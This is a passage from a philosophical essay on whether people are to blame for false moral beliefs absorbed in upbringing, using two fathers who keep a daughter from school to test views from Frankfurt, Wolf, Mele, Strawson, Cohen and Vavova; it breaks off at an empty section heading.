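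This makes it plausible that a vice sometimes explains widespread ignorance, but not that it usually does. The people who saw the truth may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. One father might have had a clever sister who hated leaving school, and another might have worked for a woman who ran a business. We could test for a vice by looking at how each man handles other comfortable beliefs. If the unquestioning father is curious and open to correction about farming, politics and his own health, laziness is a poor explanation of his views on girls. This test is imperfect, since a man can be curious about most things but avoid questions whose answers might cost him money.

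### Available to whom?

Mason and Wilson add, citing Charles Mills, that "what everyone thinks" often means what the dominant group thinks. Rosen says that nobody had ever suggested to the ancient slaveholder in his example that owning slaves was wrong, but perhaps this was true only of people the slaveholder respected. The people he separated from their children knew what he was doing to them and could have told him why he should stop. Fricker's schoolboys are in a similar position. She asks whether the better view would become available to the schoolmaster if one boy, or ten, told him he had no right to beat them, and she thinks people will disagree.

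The schoolmaster may hear the boy's protest but take it for cheek. Mason and Wilson recall another of Fricker's examples, Herbert Greenleaf in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, who doesn't take Marge Sherwood seriously because she is a woman. Fricker thinks Greenleaf is not to blame, since it would have taken an exceptional man of his time to believe her. But if people may cite their low opinion of a group as the reason they could not learn from it, the more prejudiced they are, the better their excuse will be. A man who never listens to women would then be harder to blame than one who listens and is still wrong about them.

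Victims of a practice may not always understand it. Benson's enslaved man accepted much of what his masters believed. Benson cites Laurence Thomas, who argues that slavery needed some acceptance of this kind because owners relied on enslaved people to cook their food and look after their children. Neither thinks the acceptance was ever complete. Victims may also have evidence against a practice even when they lack an argument against it. The women in Rudy-Hiller's example had no name for harassment, but they knew that they were unhappy and that they had said no.

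The unquestioning father may have such evidence at home. Suppose his daughter cries when he tells her that she won't be going back to school. He has still never heard the case against his belief, and he could say that children also cry at bedtime. But if his son's tears would have made him reconsider, he can't claim that he had no way of knowing that his daughter's might mean something. He had the evidence and gave it less weight because it came from his daughter rather than his son.

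### Prejudice that fits the evidence

Even so, a person who listens to everyone may have mostly misleading evidence. Endre Begby argues that prejudice can be reasonable in such conditions. He uses Nomy Arpaly's character Solomon, who grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are worse than men at abstract thinking. Everyone he trusts says so, and the women he knows have never had a chance to study. Begby thinks Solomon's evidence supports his belief. He even thinks Solomon might reasonably keep it after going to university and meeting women who are good at abstract thinking, because a claim about women in general allows for exceptions. If so, the informed father could accept everything the teacher tells him about her former pupils and conclude that they were unusual girls.

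Amia Srinivasan describes Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband beats her and who believes she deserves it. Her family and friends agree, nobody has ever told her otherwise, and she has thought about it carefully. Srinivasan still holds that Radha's belief is unjustified, because it comes from a patriarchal ideology that does not lead people to the truth. But it would be cruel to blame her for it.

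Begby and Srinivasan would disagree about whether the unquestioning father's belief is justified, but either could excuse him for holding it. Begby could point out that the belief fits what the father has seen and heard, and Srinivasan that the father cannot detect what is wrong with its source. Neither excuse settles whether he ought to have looked further. Mason and Wilson follow Richard Feldman in thinking that justification concerns only the evidence a person already has, and that reasons for seeking more are practical or moral. In their example, a business owner is deciding whether to buy palm oil. If she cares only about profit, she does not need to find out what happens to orangutans, but if she wants to act morally, she does.

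The same belief may therefore call for more inquiry from one person than from another. When Solomon is a boy with no power over anyone, little depends on what he thinks about women. If he becomes a teacher and must decide which pupils to enter for an examination, he should check whether he is right. The unquestioning father's decision will affect his daughter for the rest of her life, so he has a reason to ask someone about it even if nothing he has seen gives him any doubt. Zinn thinks that people can sometimes be to blame for acting on a moral belief they were not to blame for forming. The father might be one of them if he takes his daughter out of school without asking anyone outside the village what she stands to lose.

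## Is it worse to hold a false belief by default or after examining it?

The unquestioning father never asked what his daughter would lose by leaving school. The informed father heard from the teacher what his daughter would lose and took her out anyway. To compare them fairly, suppose everything else is the same. They live in the same village, learned the same view from their grandmothers, and stop paying school fees on the same day.

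Philosophers who think a belief's origin matters disagree about which father is worse, though many people would immediately say the informed one. Some of these philosophers ask whether a person had the chance to know better, and they tend to be harder on the informed father because his chance was better. Others ask whether a person looked into the matter and tend to be harder on the unquestioning father, who never did.

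### Refusing correction

The simplest charge against the informed father is that he had a chance to change his mind and refused it. Augustine made a similar argument about Donatists who heard the official records and still wouldn't give way. The informed father can't use the unquestioning father's excuse that nobody ever told him.

But losing an excuse is different from doing something wrong. A juror who listens to the defence and votes to convict because it didn't persuade her hasn't refused anything. Saying that the father "refused" correction suggests that he at least half saw that the teacher was right and pushed the thought away. If he did, he is worse than his neighbour on almost any view, because he was dishonest with himself about his daughter's future. If he didn't, we still need to know why the teacher failed to persuade him.

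### Making a belief one's own

Even if the informed father listened honestly, he may be worse because he has made the belief his own. Before the teacher came, he was repeating what his grandmother had told him, but now he has examined the belief and stands by it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote mainly about desires, gave the best-known account of what makes an attitude a person's own.

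Frankfurt was improving on an idea, found in Thomas Hobbes, that people act freely when their own will causes what they do. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, point out that this idea gives the wrong answer about a kleptomaniac, who seems unfree even though her own desire to steal causes her thefts. Frankfurt explained the difference by saying that people also have desires about their desires. The kleptomaniac wants to steal but may wish that this desire didn't move her, so when she steals she acts against what she wants on reflection. A thief who likes being a thief has no such conflict, so in Frankfurt's terms he identifies with his greed and his thefts are fully his own.

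Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later version of Frankfurt's account. It holds that a person is responsible for acting on a desire if he is "wholeheartedly behind it" and the desire fits reasonably well with the rest of his psychology. Frankfurt wrote that, in that case, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes that Frankfurt's account can be extended to beliefs in two ways. In one, a belief is a person's own if she has the right kind of desire about it. A man who notices that he trusts women's technical advice less than men's, and wishes he didn't, would then not fully own that attitude. The informed father would own his belief if he thought about it and was glad to go on believing it. The unquestioning father has never reflected on his belief, so he seems to own it less.

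This conclusion depends on how much endorsement requires. Gary Watson objected that one can ask whether a person endorses her desires about her desires, and then whether she endorses that endorsement. In a passage quoted in Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, he says it is arbitrary to declare that the questions stop. Frankfurt later required less of people. Holton's *Identification* explains that he came to treat identifying with a desire as accepting it, which a person can do without approving of it. He also appealed to satisfaction, which is roughly having no inclination to change. Peeters thinks these ideas stop the regress of questions but doesn't think they are enough to make someone a person in Frankfurt's sense.

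If satisfaction is enough, the unquestioning father qualifies easily, because he has been content with his opinion of girls for thirty years. If the informed father lay awake after the teacher left, wondering whether she was right, he is less wholehearted than his neighbour and might qualify less well.

Another account of ownership has a similar result. In *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, Matheson proposes that an attitude is a person's own if it belongs to, or partly rests on, a coherent set of psychological states. A view absorbed in childhood often fits well with everything else a man thinks about marriage, money and housework. After the teacher's visit, the informed father also knows about girls who stayed at school and did well, and this knowledge fits less well with his other views.

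Examining a belief doesn't automatically make it more one's own. It may give a person new reasons that he is prepared to defend, and others can then hold him to them. But the reasons he gives may also be inherited. The informed father, for instance, may have answered the teacher with something his grandmother used to say.

### The inquiry he never made

Someone who thinks the default belief is worse can point out that the unquestioning father never examined his. *An aretaic account of responsibility for beliefs* (Luvisotto, 2021) describes two voters who both believe that Mr X would be a great president. One believes it because a favourite tabloid says so. The other has read Mr X's declarations, followed his political moves and concluded that he has the right policies. On the usual accounts of responsibility for belief, we can criticise the tabloid reader for relying passively on the newspaper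 instead of trying to get into a good position to judge. If Mr X turns out to be a disaster, both voters were wrong, but the second had at least looked into him first.

The unquestioning father resembles the tabloid reader, and his decision matters more to his daughter than one vote does to anyone. But if Mr X's policies are openly cruel, the careful voter has read about the cruelty and liked it, while the tabloid reader may not know about it. Luvisotto thinks people are responsible for a belief to the extent that it expresses their sensitivity to reasons, which their values shape. On that account, the careful voter's research could make the belief more blameworthy.

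A pure duty of inquiry leaves no room for this, because it consists only of what Harman calls procedural obligations, such as considering an objection. She distinguishes these from an obligation to believe only what one's evidence supports, since a person can try hard to get a question right and still end up with an unsupported belief. Suppose the informed father spends an evening with the teacher, talks it over with his wife and thinks about it for a week. Under such a duty, he has done enough to be blameless whether he concludes that his daughter should stay at school or that her life matters less than her brother's. His neighbour is to blame because he reached the second conclusion without thinking about it.

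It is hard to accept that blame depends only on inquiry when the inquiry makes a person's view worse. The informed father might have begun with a vague idea that girls need a little less school, then decided after weeks of careful thought that daughters exist to serve their brothers. If only inquiry matters, he has an excuse that his neighbour lacks, although his neighbour's view is milder.

One could defend the excuse by saying that people should act on what they know. In Harman's example, a doctor named Evan has three medicines. Medicine A will cure his patient but has an unpleasant side effect. One of B and C will cure the patient with no side effects and the other will kill him, but Evan can't tell which is which. He knows that A isn't the best medicine available, but he gives it to the patient, which is clearly what he should do given what he knows. In the same way, perhaps the informed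 father should act on the view he reached after a proper inquiry.

Harman accepts the point about Evan but denies that it extends to moral mistakes. Evan is excused because he did not know the facts, just as Anne is excused because she mistook cyanide for sugar. The informed father, however, may know exactly what his daughter will lose.

A defender of the duty of inquiry could reply that a good inquiry gives fair weight to the daughter's interests, so a father who concludes that she matters less hasn't inquired properly. The defender would then avoid excusing cruelty but would be judging the inquiry partly by its conclusion, so blame would depend on what the father believes as well as on what he did to find out.

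It is also unclear that the informed father was much more diligent. He didn't look for the teacher; she came to his door, and if she had started at the other end of the village, she would have visited his neighbour instead. A father who walks to the next town to ask what educated girls do there shows much more concern for the truth than one who was at home when somebody came to tell him. And if Rosen is right, the unquestioning father isn't to blame for failing to ask unless he knew he ought to.

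### The same lack of concern

Arpaly and Harman would judge each man by how much he cares about his daughter, not by how he came to his belief. If both men think a daughter's future matters less than her brother's, they have the same fault and are equally to blame, even though only one of them has thought about it. His having thought about it may still affect how confident we can be in blaming them.

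Suppose a hundred fathers hold the view by default, and sixty of them would give it up if the teacher told them what their daughters were losing. Before she speaks to them, there is a sixty per cent chance that any given father would change his mind. Afterwards, only the other forty still hold the view. We therefore have reason to think worse of a father who still holds it after hearing her, even though hearing her didn't make him any worse. A father who hasn't heard her may be just as indifferent, but we can't yet tell whether he is.

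This is evidence of indifference, but it isn't conclusive. Some of the forty may have kept their view because the teacher argued badly, or because they distrust anyone from the city. A man's reply is usually better evidence than the fact that he wasn't persuaded. A father who says that the road to school is dangerous after dark is at least thinking about his daughter, while one who says that it can't be helped because somebody has to do the washing seems to be thinking about the housework instead.

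The unquestioning father has never had to give such a reply, so we have to look at how he treats his daughter in other matters. His opinion about school probably comes from a mistake about what is good for her if he would walk all night to fetch her a doctor, as he would for his son, but probably not if he would wait until morning for her and not for his son.

In *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, Björnsson makes the view that blame depends on concern more precise. He proposes that a person is to blame for something if and only if it is morally bad and happened, in a normal way, because their will fell short of moral requirements. How much they are to blame may depend partly on how bad their will had to be to explain what happened.

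This might distinguish the two fathers even if they are equally callous. Ordinary inattention can explain why a man keeps a belief that nobody has challenged, but something worse is usually needed to explain why he keeps it after a teacher has told him plainly what his daughter will lose. The unquestioning father may have been just as ready to ignore the teacher, but he didn't have to be that indifferent to keep his belief.

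### The dictator's son

All this assumes that the informed father's verdict on the teacher's case was his own. But his upbringing may also have given him the standards he used to judge it. As a boy he learned what makes a good life for a woman and which strangers are worth listening to. If he used those standards to decide whether they were right, it is not surprising that he found nothing wrong with them.

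Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, raises this problem with the story of JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his days with his father, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he emphatically answers yes.

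JoJo meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as anyone could, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for what he does. She thinks it unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She doesn't conclude that people must create themselves before they can be responsible, since nobody could do that. She proposes instead that a responsible person must be sane, in a sense she adapts from the criminal law. Faraci and Shoemaker set out her view as three conditions:

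- the person can govern their actions by their desires;
- they can govern their desires by their deep self, meaning their highest-order desires or their values;
- their deep self is sane, which includes being able to tell right from wrong.

JoJo fails only the last condition. Wolf thinks many Nazis, slaveowners and male chauvinists failed it too, at least in part. Their societies or childhoods gave them mistaken values that they could not help having, so they were not fully responsible for acting on them.

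Both fathers might have this excuse. The neighbour who learned at home that girls need as much schooling as boys had no more choice about his values than they did, but Wolf would still hold him responsible, because she thinks an upbringing undermines responsibility only when it leaves people unable to see what matters. On her view, then, the bad content of a belief can reduce blame. Adams counted the Hitler Youth officer's evil beliefs against him, but for Wolf such beliefs may be a sign that their holder couldn't see what matters.

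On this view, the teacher's visit matters only if the informed father was able to appreciate what she told him. If he was, he has no excuse of this kind. But we can't tell whether he was from his failure to change his mind. He may be stubborn, and so more to blame than his neighbour, or his upbringing may have affected him more deeply.

Faraci and Shoemaker, who later tested the case in an experiment, found that their own students resisted the idea that JoJo wasn't responsible. The students could hardly believe that a grown man would be unable to recognise that torture is wrong. They reluctantly accepted the idea only when their teachers stressed how isolated JoJo was, with no links to the outside world and propaganda in all the media. They thought Uday Hussein, a real dictator's son, was fully responsible. The fathers have been far less isolated than this version of JoJo. They live with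 women and girls, and they understand well enough why a boy should go to school.

### Values implanted overnight

Alfred Mele challenges Frankfurt further with stories in which people acquire their values in a single night. As Wenzel explains in *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's book of that name, the stories compare people who have the same relevant states of mind on a given day but very different histories. Chuck has worked for years to make himself merciless. Sally is one of the kindest people alive until manipulators give her Chuck's values while she sleeps. The next day, both do the same terrible thing. Mele thinks Chuck is guilty and Sally isn't, although she wholeheartedly endorses what she does.

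Mele bases a limited principle on such cases. A person isn't morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, their values left no room even for a desire to do such a thing.
2. They were responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators recently transformed their values, without their consent, in a way that made the action attractive.
4. Because of this, they either cannot bring themselves to do anything else, or can do so only because of the implanted values, which are radically unlike the ones they lost.

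Neither father meets these conditions, since neither ever had better values for his grandmother to erase. The principle leaves open whether some other kind of history excuses them. But conclusions about Sally can't be applied directly to the fathers, because much of the sympathy for her comes from knowing what she was like before.

Wenzel suggests that Frankfurt could agree about Sally by saying that she isn't really herself that day and so doesn't truly identify with what she does. Frankfurt would have to give up his claim that it doesn't matter how people came to be as they are. The fathers couldn't use this defence, because they have no other selves to go back to.

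Björnsson discusses a case closer to theirs. Billy is a good parent to three children, aged two, four and five, until manipulators implant selfish values in him overnight. The next morning he sneaks out to play golf, leaving the children home alone. He could still have stayed, though he had very little inclination to. Björnsson thinks the manipulation may reduce Billy's blame, because we can perhaps demand less of someone with such selfish values and because Billy's selfishness, unlike most people's, didn't grow out of his own earlier failures. But Björnsson doubts that it removes the blame altogether.

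Björnsson thinks people waver about Billy because they switch between two ways of explaining what he did. If a house burns down, most people will say that lightning caused the fire, while a fire engineer may say that the house burned down because it had no lightning rod. In the same way, Billy's selfishness seems to be just one step in what the manipulators brought about when we think about them, but it seems to be the reason his children are alone when we picture him creeping past their bedroom. Björnsson thinks the everyday perspective, which focuses on Billy's selfishness, is the right one for assigning blame. Matthew Talbert, in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame*, also holds that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

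The same switch may explain some of the disagreement about upbringing. The unquestioning father's opinion seems to be his grandmother's when we think about her, but his own when we think about him telling his daughter to stay at home. This would explain why people feel pulled both ways, but it wouldn't prove that the second perspective is right. Someone who excuses Billy completely could say that the everyday perspective works only because we usually know nothing about the manipulators.

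### Does an upbringing work like an implant?

It can't matter that an ordinary upbringing is slower than an implant, because Sally would have much the same complaint if manipulators took ten years to make her cruel without her knowledge. Whether somebody meant to shape the person doesn't seem to matter either. In a passage quoted by The Information Philosopher, Daniel Dennett points out that educators also design what they do to us for their own ends, above all to make us reliable moral agents. He asks how we can tell good education from dubious propaganda and bad brainwashing.

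Miller proposes that a person isn't blameworthy for a value if they acquired it in a way that completely bypassed their ability to reason and have been unable to shed it ever since. Someone who could have shed an implanted value may become blameworthy for keeping it, even though they weren't to blame for acquiring it.

It is hard to say whether the fathers' upbringing bypassed their reason. A boy who believes his grandmother because she is usually right is using some judgment, but a three-year-old has little judgment to bypass. Later experience may matter more. Unlike Jason, the charity worker with implanted values, a boy raised this way can still learn from what he sees as he grows up, such as his sisters doing sums and making plans.

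The unquestioning father has never tried to give up his belief, so we don't know whether he could. The informed father has kept his through one conversation with the teacher, which is weak evidence that he can't give it up. People often change their minds about such things months later, when nobody will see them give way.

Mele gives another reason to distinguish upbringing from implantation. He imagines a kind little boy called Mickey, who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators replace Mickey's values overnight with those of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey had already begun to learn from the consequences of his actions and adjust his behaviour, so he had some control over the values the manipulators took away.

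Michael McKenna replies that in such cases a child's starting values are "just dumb luck". He suggests that, for ordinary children, the content of their first values matters rather than how they acquired them, because some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's ability to become a moral agent at all. Mele agrees that some values might do this, but still thinks that how Mickey got his new values counts in Mickey's favour.

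If Mele is right, most upbringings differ from implantation because children take some part in forming their own values. The difference is one of degree, since children have less say in some homes than in others. JoJo had very little, and a boy in the Hitler Youth had less than one whose parents liked to debate at dinner. But in one respect an upbringing may excuse more than an implant does. Sally remembers caring about other people, so she can compare her new values with her old ones, while the unquestioning father has never seen his daughter any other way.

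The fathers are not necessarily to blame for their belief just because nobody else is. The grandmother may have been honestly mistaken, and the boy who believed her was six. Dennett attributed to Mele the principle that people are responsible for their own condition if nobody else is, but The Information Philosopher reports that Mele rejects it because sometimes nobody is responsible.

### Taking responsibility

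John Fischer and Mark Ravizza agree that history matters, but they think responsibility also requires something positive in a person's past. In their view, people are responsible for what they do if it comes from a mechanism, such as deliberation or habit, that responds suitably to reasons and is the person's own. As Mele sets out their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

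- they see that their choices and actions have effects in the world;
- they see themselves as fair targets for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude when they act in this way;
- they hold these beliefs because of their evidence.

Most children come to meet these conditions in ordinary life. A boy leaves the gate open, the goats get out, his mother is angry with him, and he learns to see why. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore allow that upbringing makes people responsible, though it sometimes excuses them. Both fathers have presumably taken responsibility for how they generally think and act, and neither had to examine this particular belief to do so. The unquestioning father could still object that he isn't really deliberating when he acts on custom. But if he accepts that other people may resent him for what he does out of habit, he has taken responsibility for the habit too.

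Mele doubts that it matters how people come to believe that they can deserve praise or blame. He imagines Phil, a generous man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves either. One night, surgeons give Phil the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him that credit just because surgeons gave him the belief.

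### Choosing the self that chooses

Galen Strawson argues that neither upbringing nor reflection can make anyone responsible in the deepest sense. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls this the Basic Argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some mental respects.
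3. For that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded in becoming so.
4. They could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values that they already had.
5. They must therefore be responsible for those earlier values, which they must have chosen in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

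Strawson uses "true responsibility" to mean the kind that would make sense of the idea that eternal punishment in hell could be just. He accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that heredity and early experience first make them what they are, and then determine how they try to change and how far they succeed. Chance may also play a part, but it can't make anyone responsible for what they are.

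The argument applies to the informed father. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson suggests that simply endorsing one's existing nature, while having the power to change it, would be a limiting case of choosing it. The informed father did this at most, but he endorsed his outlook by standards he already had, and he would have to be responsible for those too. His evening with the teacher therefore leaves him no closer to true responsibility than his neighbour.

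This argument doesn't give people with bad upbringings a special excuse. The teacher didn't choose the values that made her visit the village either, and if nobody is truly responsible, she doesn't truly deserve any credit. Strawson also allows, in *The Bounds of Freedom*, that ordinary adults can in an important sense be fully responsible for what they do, although they didn't create themselves. Someone who accepts his argument could still think one father is more to blame than the other in this more modest sense.

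Others reject the demand for self-creation. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports it and partly contradicts it, which weakens the case for it. Moya (2006), in *Overcoming Scepticism?*, objects to the role of choice in the argument. He thinks people usually act on their beliefs about what is worth doing without consciously deciding to, and that we fully credit them for some achievements even though they never chose the principles behind them.

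For example, someone might return a lost wallet because it never occurs to her to keep it. Nobody thinks less of her for never having chosen to be honest, and she may deserve more credit than someone who had to think about it. If this is right, a man who has never considered that his daughter might matter as much as his son could be fully to blame for believing she matters less, even though he never chose that belief. Moya is more cautious, admitting he has no decisive refutation of scepticism and suggesting that people may deserve blame less often than we assume.

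Both men in the table believe a daughter's future matters less than a son's, and the informed father gave the teacher a fair hearing.

| Theory | Unquestioning father | Informed father |
|---|---|---|
| Access to better views | Less to blame, and perhaps excused | More to blame |
| Frankfurt's endorsement | To blame if being content with the belief is enough | To blame unless he has serious reservations |
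| Pure duty of inquiry | To blame if he had a duty to ask | Excused |
| Rosen | Excused unless he knowingly neglected to ask | Excused on the same condition |
| Quality of will | To blame | Equally to blame, or somewhat more on Björnsson's measure |
| Wolf | At least partly excused if he could not see the wrong | Excused on the same condition |
| Mele | Not excused by the principle about implanted values | Not excused by it either |
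| Fischer and Ravizza | To blame if his habit of following custom responds to reasons | To blame if his deliberation does |
| Strawson | Not truly responsible | Not truly responsible |

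## Must people reconsider a belief once they see that upbringing explains it?

Both fathers took their view of girls from their grandmothers, but neither has had to think about that. Suppose the teacher, on her way out, tells the informed father that he would agree with her if he had grown up in her town. He has to admit that she is probably right. John Stuart Mill thought this kind of fact rarely troubles people. In *On Liberty* (1859), he described a man who trusts his own party, sect or class against all the others, although "mere accident" has decided which one he trusts. Mill thought that if this man belonged to the Church of England because he lived in London, similar influences in Peking would have led him to Buddhism or Confucianism instead.

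Mill added that whole ages are no more infallible than individuals. This gives the father a reason not to rely on the village's agreement, but it doesn't settle what he should do instead. He might give up his belief, hold it less firmly, or ask somebody about it. Whether he would be to blame for doing none of these is a separate question.

### How many people keep their childhood religion

In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 56 per cent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion. Another 35 per cent no longer do, and 9 per cent grew up without a religion and still have none. The researchers count a Methodist who becomes a Baptist as having stayed, because both are Protestants, so the 56 per cent includes some people who changed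 their minds. Among Americans who grew up in a religion, 82 per cent of those from highly religious homes have kept it, compared with 47 per cent of those from the least religious homes.

Mill's remark fits Poland better than South Korea. Lesage, Starr and Miner (2025), also at Pew, studied religious switching around the world. According to the National Catholic Reporter, they found that only 5 per cent of adults in Poland have left the religion they grew up in, compared with half in South Korea.

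These figures record what people call themselves, and some people keep a religion for reasons other than its teachings. Americans who have been Jewish all their lives, for example, mention its traditions and sense of community more often than its teachings. Keeping a belief also doesn't show that upbringing is the reason for keeping it. When Alper and colleagues asked people why they had stayed in their childhood religion, 64 per cent said that believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason, while only 39 per cent said this of familiarity. But if people chose a religion purely on its merits, it would be very surprising for more than half of them to choose the one they already had.

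### The separated twins

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen turned a worry like Mill's into an argument. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. They meet after twenty years and argue about religion. Each has heard the other's arguments before and can answer them, so neither changes her mind. Then each realises that if she had been raised in her sister's place, she would almost certainly now hold her sister's religion. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to keep their beliefs, even though neither has heard a new argument.

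The twins can still agree that Christianity is true until they meet a Jewish triplet, and that God exists until they meet an atheist quadruplet. People without a twin have the same problem, since they can imagine having one.

Cohen was thinking partly of himself. He grew up in the communist movement in Montreal and remained a firm egalitarian. He thought that if he had grown up in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city instead of the working-class one, he might have learned less radical views that were no less well supported.

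Cohen aimed this warning at inherited beliefs that have "passed the test of reflection", not at unexamined ones. Each twin has considered the grounds for her faith and keeps it only because it survived. The Catholic twin's reasoning may fully explain why she is a Christian, but it doesn't explain why she is a Catholic rather than a Presbyterian, because her sister reasoned just as well.

So an examined belief can still be an inherited one. The informed father may have thought hard about girls' schooling, but people in the teacher's town, who started from the opposite view, may have too.

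In slightly simpler words, Cohen's argument runs as follows:

1. It is not rational to believe something rather than a rival view if you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival view.
3. Many people who keep a belief from their upbringing realise, or could easily come to realise, that they hold it rather than a rival view because of how they grew up, and not because they have better grounds.
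4. Their beliefs are therefore irrational, and so, to that extent, are they.

Cohen found the premises hard to fault, but few people would call a thoughtful Catholic or socialist irrational. He wasn't sure the argument was sound, and he kept his egalitarian views.

Cohen suspected that life would be bland if people gave up all their religious and political beliefs, though someone hostile to religion and politics might welcome the conclusion and tell them to do so. He also had an example from outside religion and politics. In 1961 he could have done graduate work in philosophy at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which depend on more than meaning. "All bachelors are unmarried"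 is analytic if anything is, while "All bachelors are tetchy and demanding" would be synthetic if it were true.

In his second year Cohen read an article by Willard Van Orman Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, who denied that there was any such distinction. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but he didn't want to reject Quine's view merely for that reason. He worked through the arguments, read several replies, and decided that Quine was wrong. Yet most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen couldn't believe that this was a coincidence. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

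### When one side has better grounds

Cohen did not think that every inherited belief is questionable. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round would have thought it flat if his parents had taught him that. This needn't bother him, because he has overwhelming grounds for his belief, unlike a flat-earther.

The teacher can give a similar answer if the informed father points out that she would agree with him had she grown up in his village. She has taught girls for years and seen what they went on to do, whereas his grandmother never met a woman with a full education. But the teacher's experience helps only with the factual part of their dispute. If he knows what his daughter could do with an education and still thinks her future counts for less than her brother's, the later careers of the teacher's pupils don't bear directly on his mistake.

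Cohen also considered the idea that every community understands its own view more deeply than outsiders do. He had often dismissed attacks on Marxism as superficial, and he supposed that Catholics had often done the same with attacks on their Church. If insiders see a stronger case than outsiders, perhaps they have better grounds for their belief. Cohen agreed that this explains how equally intelligent people can end up with opposite beliefs. But he thought it didn't help a believer decide whether to go on believing, since people on the other side presumably see an equally deep case for their own view.

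The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that Cohen's standard would condemn ordinary disagreements. Two people see the same play and agree about its strengths and weaknesses, but one cares more about the strengths. Something in their histories must explain this difference, yet neither seems irrational. Cohen answered that whether they are irrational depends on what they think explains the difference. Both can comfortably keep their opinions if each believes he is the better judge of plays, but it is odd for them to persist if they agree that they merely have different backgrounds. Conceit alone does not make a theatregoer rational, because the second premise requires him to be *justified* in thinking himself the better judge.

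### What an upbringing is evidence of

Roger White argued in 2010 that facts about where a belief came from don't challenge it by themselves, but only when they indicate something else, such as disagreement. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) describes how White tested this idea by removing the disagreement from Cohen's story. He imagined that Harvard had no graduate students, but that Cohen had good reason to think any it did have would reject the analytic/synthetic distinction. White granted that Cohen's belief would still be in trouble. But he thought this might be because Harvard's professors could make a strong case to intelligent students, in which case Cohen would be worrying about a disagreement that just hasn't happened.

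White also thought that people must sometimes be able to rely on their own reasoning without independent proof that it is sound. If Cohen's evidence supports the distinction, he can conclude that a philosopher who saw the same evidence and rejected the distinction was not being fully rational. Cormick (2019), in *Sobre el etnocentrismo y la paradoja de la convicción*, points out that the twins cannot conclude this about each other, because Cohen stipulates that the evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them.

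Vavova thinks White is wrong to reduce the problem to disagreement. If a dictator brainwashed a whole country into the same opinion, nobody there would disagree, but a citizen who found out about the brainwashing should still worry. She also rejects Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that people with good reasons for a belief can simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it.

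To show why, she imagines an experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The data seem to show overwhelmingly that they do, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the researchers email you to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data in a particular way, and that they can't tell you which video you saw. You could not reasonably reply that you were lucky and saw the harmless video, since pets do help and you believe they do. That reply relies on the opinion the email gave you reason to doubt.

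Anyone's judgment might be distorted, but the email makes it about fifty per cent likely that yours was. Vavova bases her principle on this difference between possible and probable error. She holds that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, and as far as they can. The reason must be independent of the belief and of their arguments for it. She rejects a stricter rule, on which people would have to revise any belief unless they had independent reason to think they were *not* mistaken. Nobody can check all their beliefs without relying on any of them, so the stricter rule would lead to general scepticism.

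Vavova's principle implies that Cohen should have become less confident if he thought Harvard and Oxford were equally good places to learn philosophy. Their students reached opposite conclusions, so something was misleading one group, possibly his own. But if Quine was very charismatic and A. J. Ayer, the best-known philosopher at Oxford, was a bore, Cohen could have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charisma. He would then have had less reason to doubt his own belief.

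The informed father has independent reasons for doubt even if he sets aside everything he thinks about girls. He knows that his grandmother rarely left the village and that his belief saves him money. Neither fact shows that he is wrong, and Vavova gives no formula for how much confidence he should lose. But he would hesitate to trust a neighbour's opinion of a horse if the neighbour had never seen it and stood to gain from the sale.

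Vavova's principle requires less of someone whose upbringing shaped their beliefs more thoroughly. She imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all rest on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge by, so her principle doesn't require him to revise his belief in it. Similarly, a man whose ideas about work, marriage and God all depended on women's place in the home might have less reason to revise than a man with a shallow prejudice. But few real people are much like this. The father's knowledge of roads, prices and his own children's moods, for example, doesn't depend on his view of women.

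### Causes and reasons

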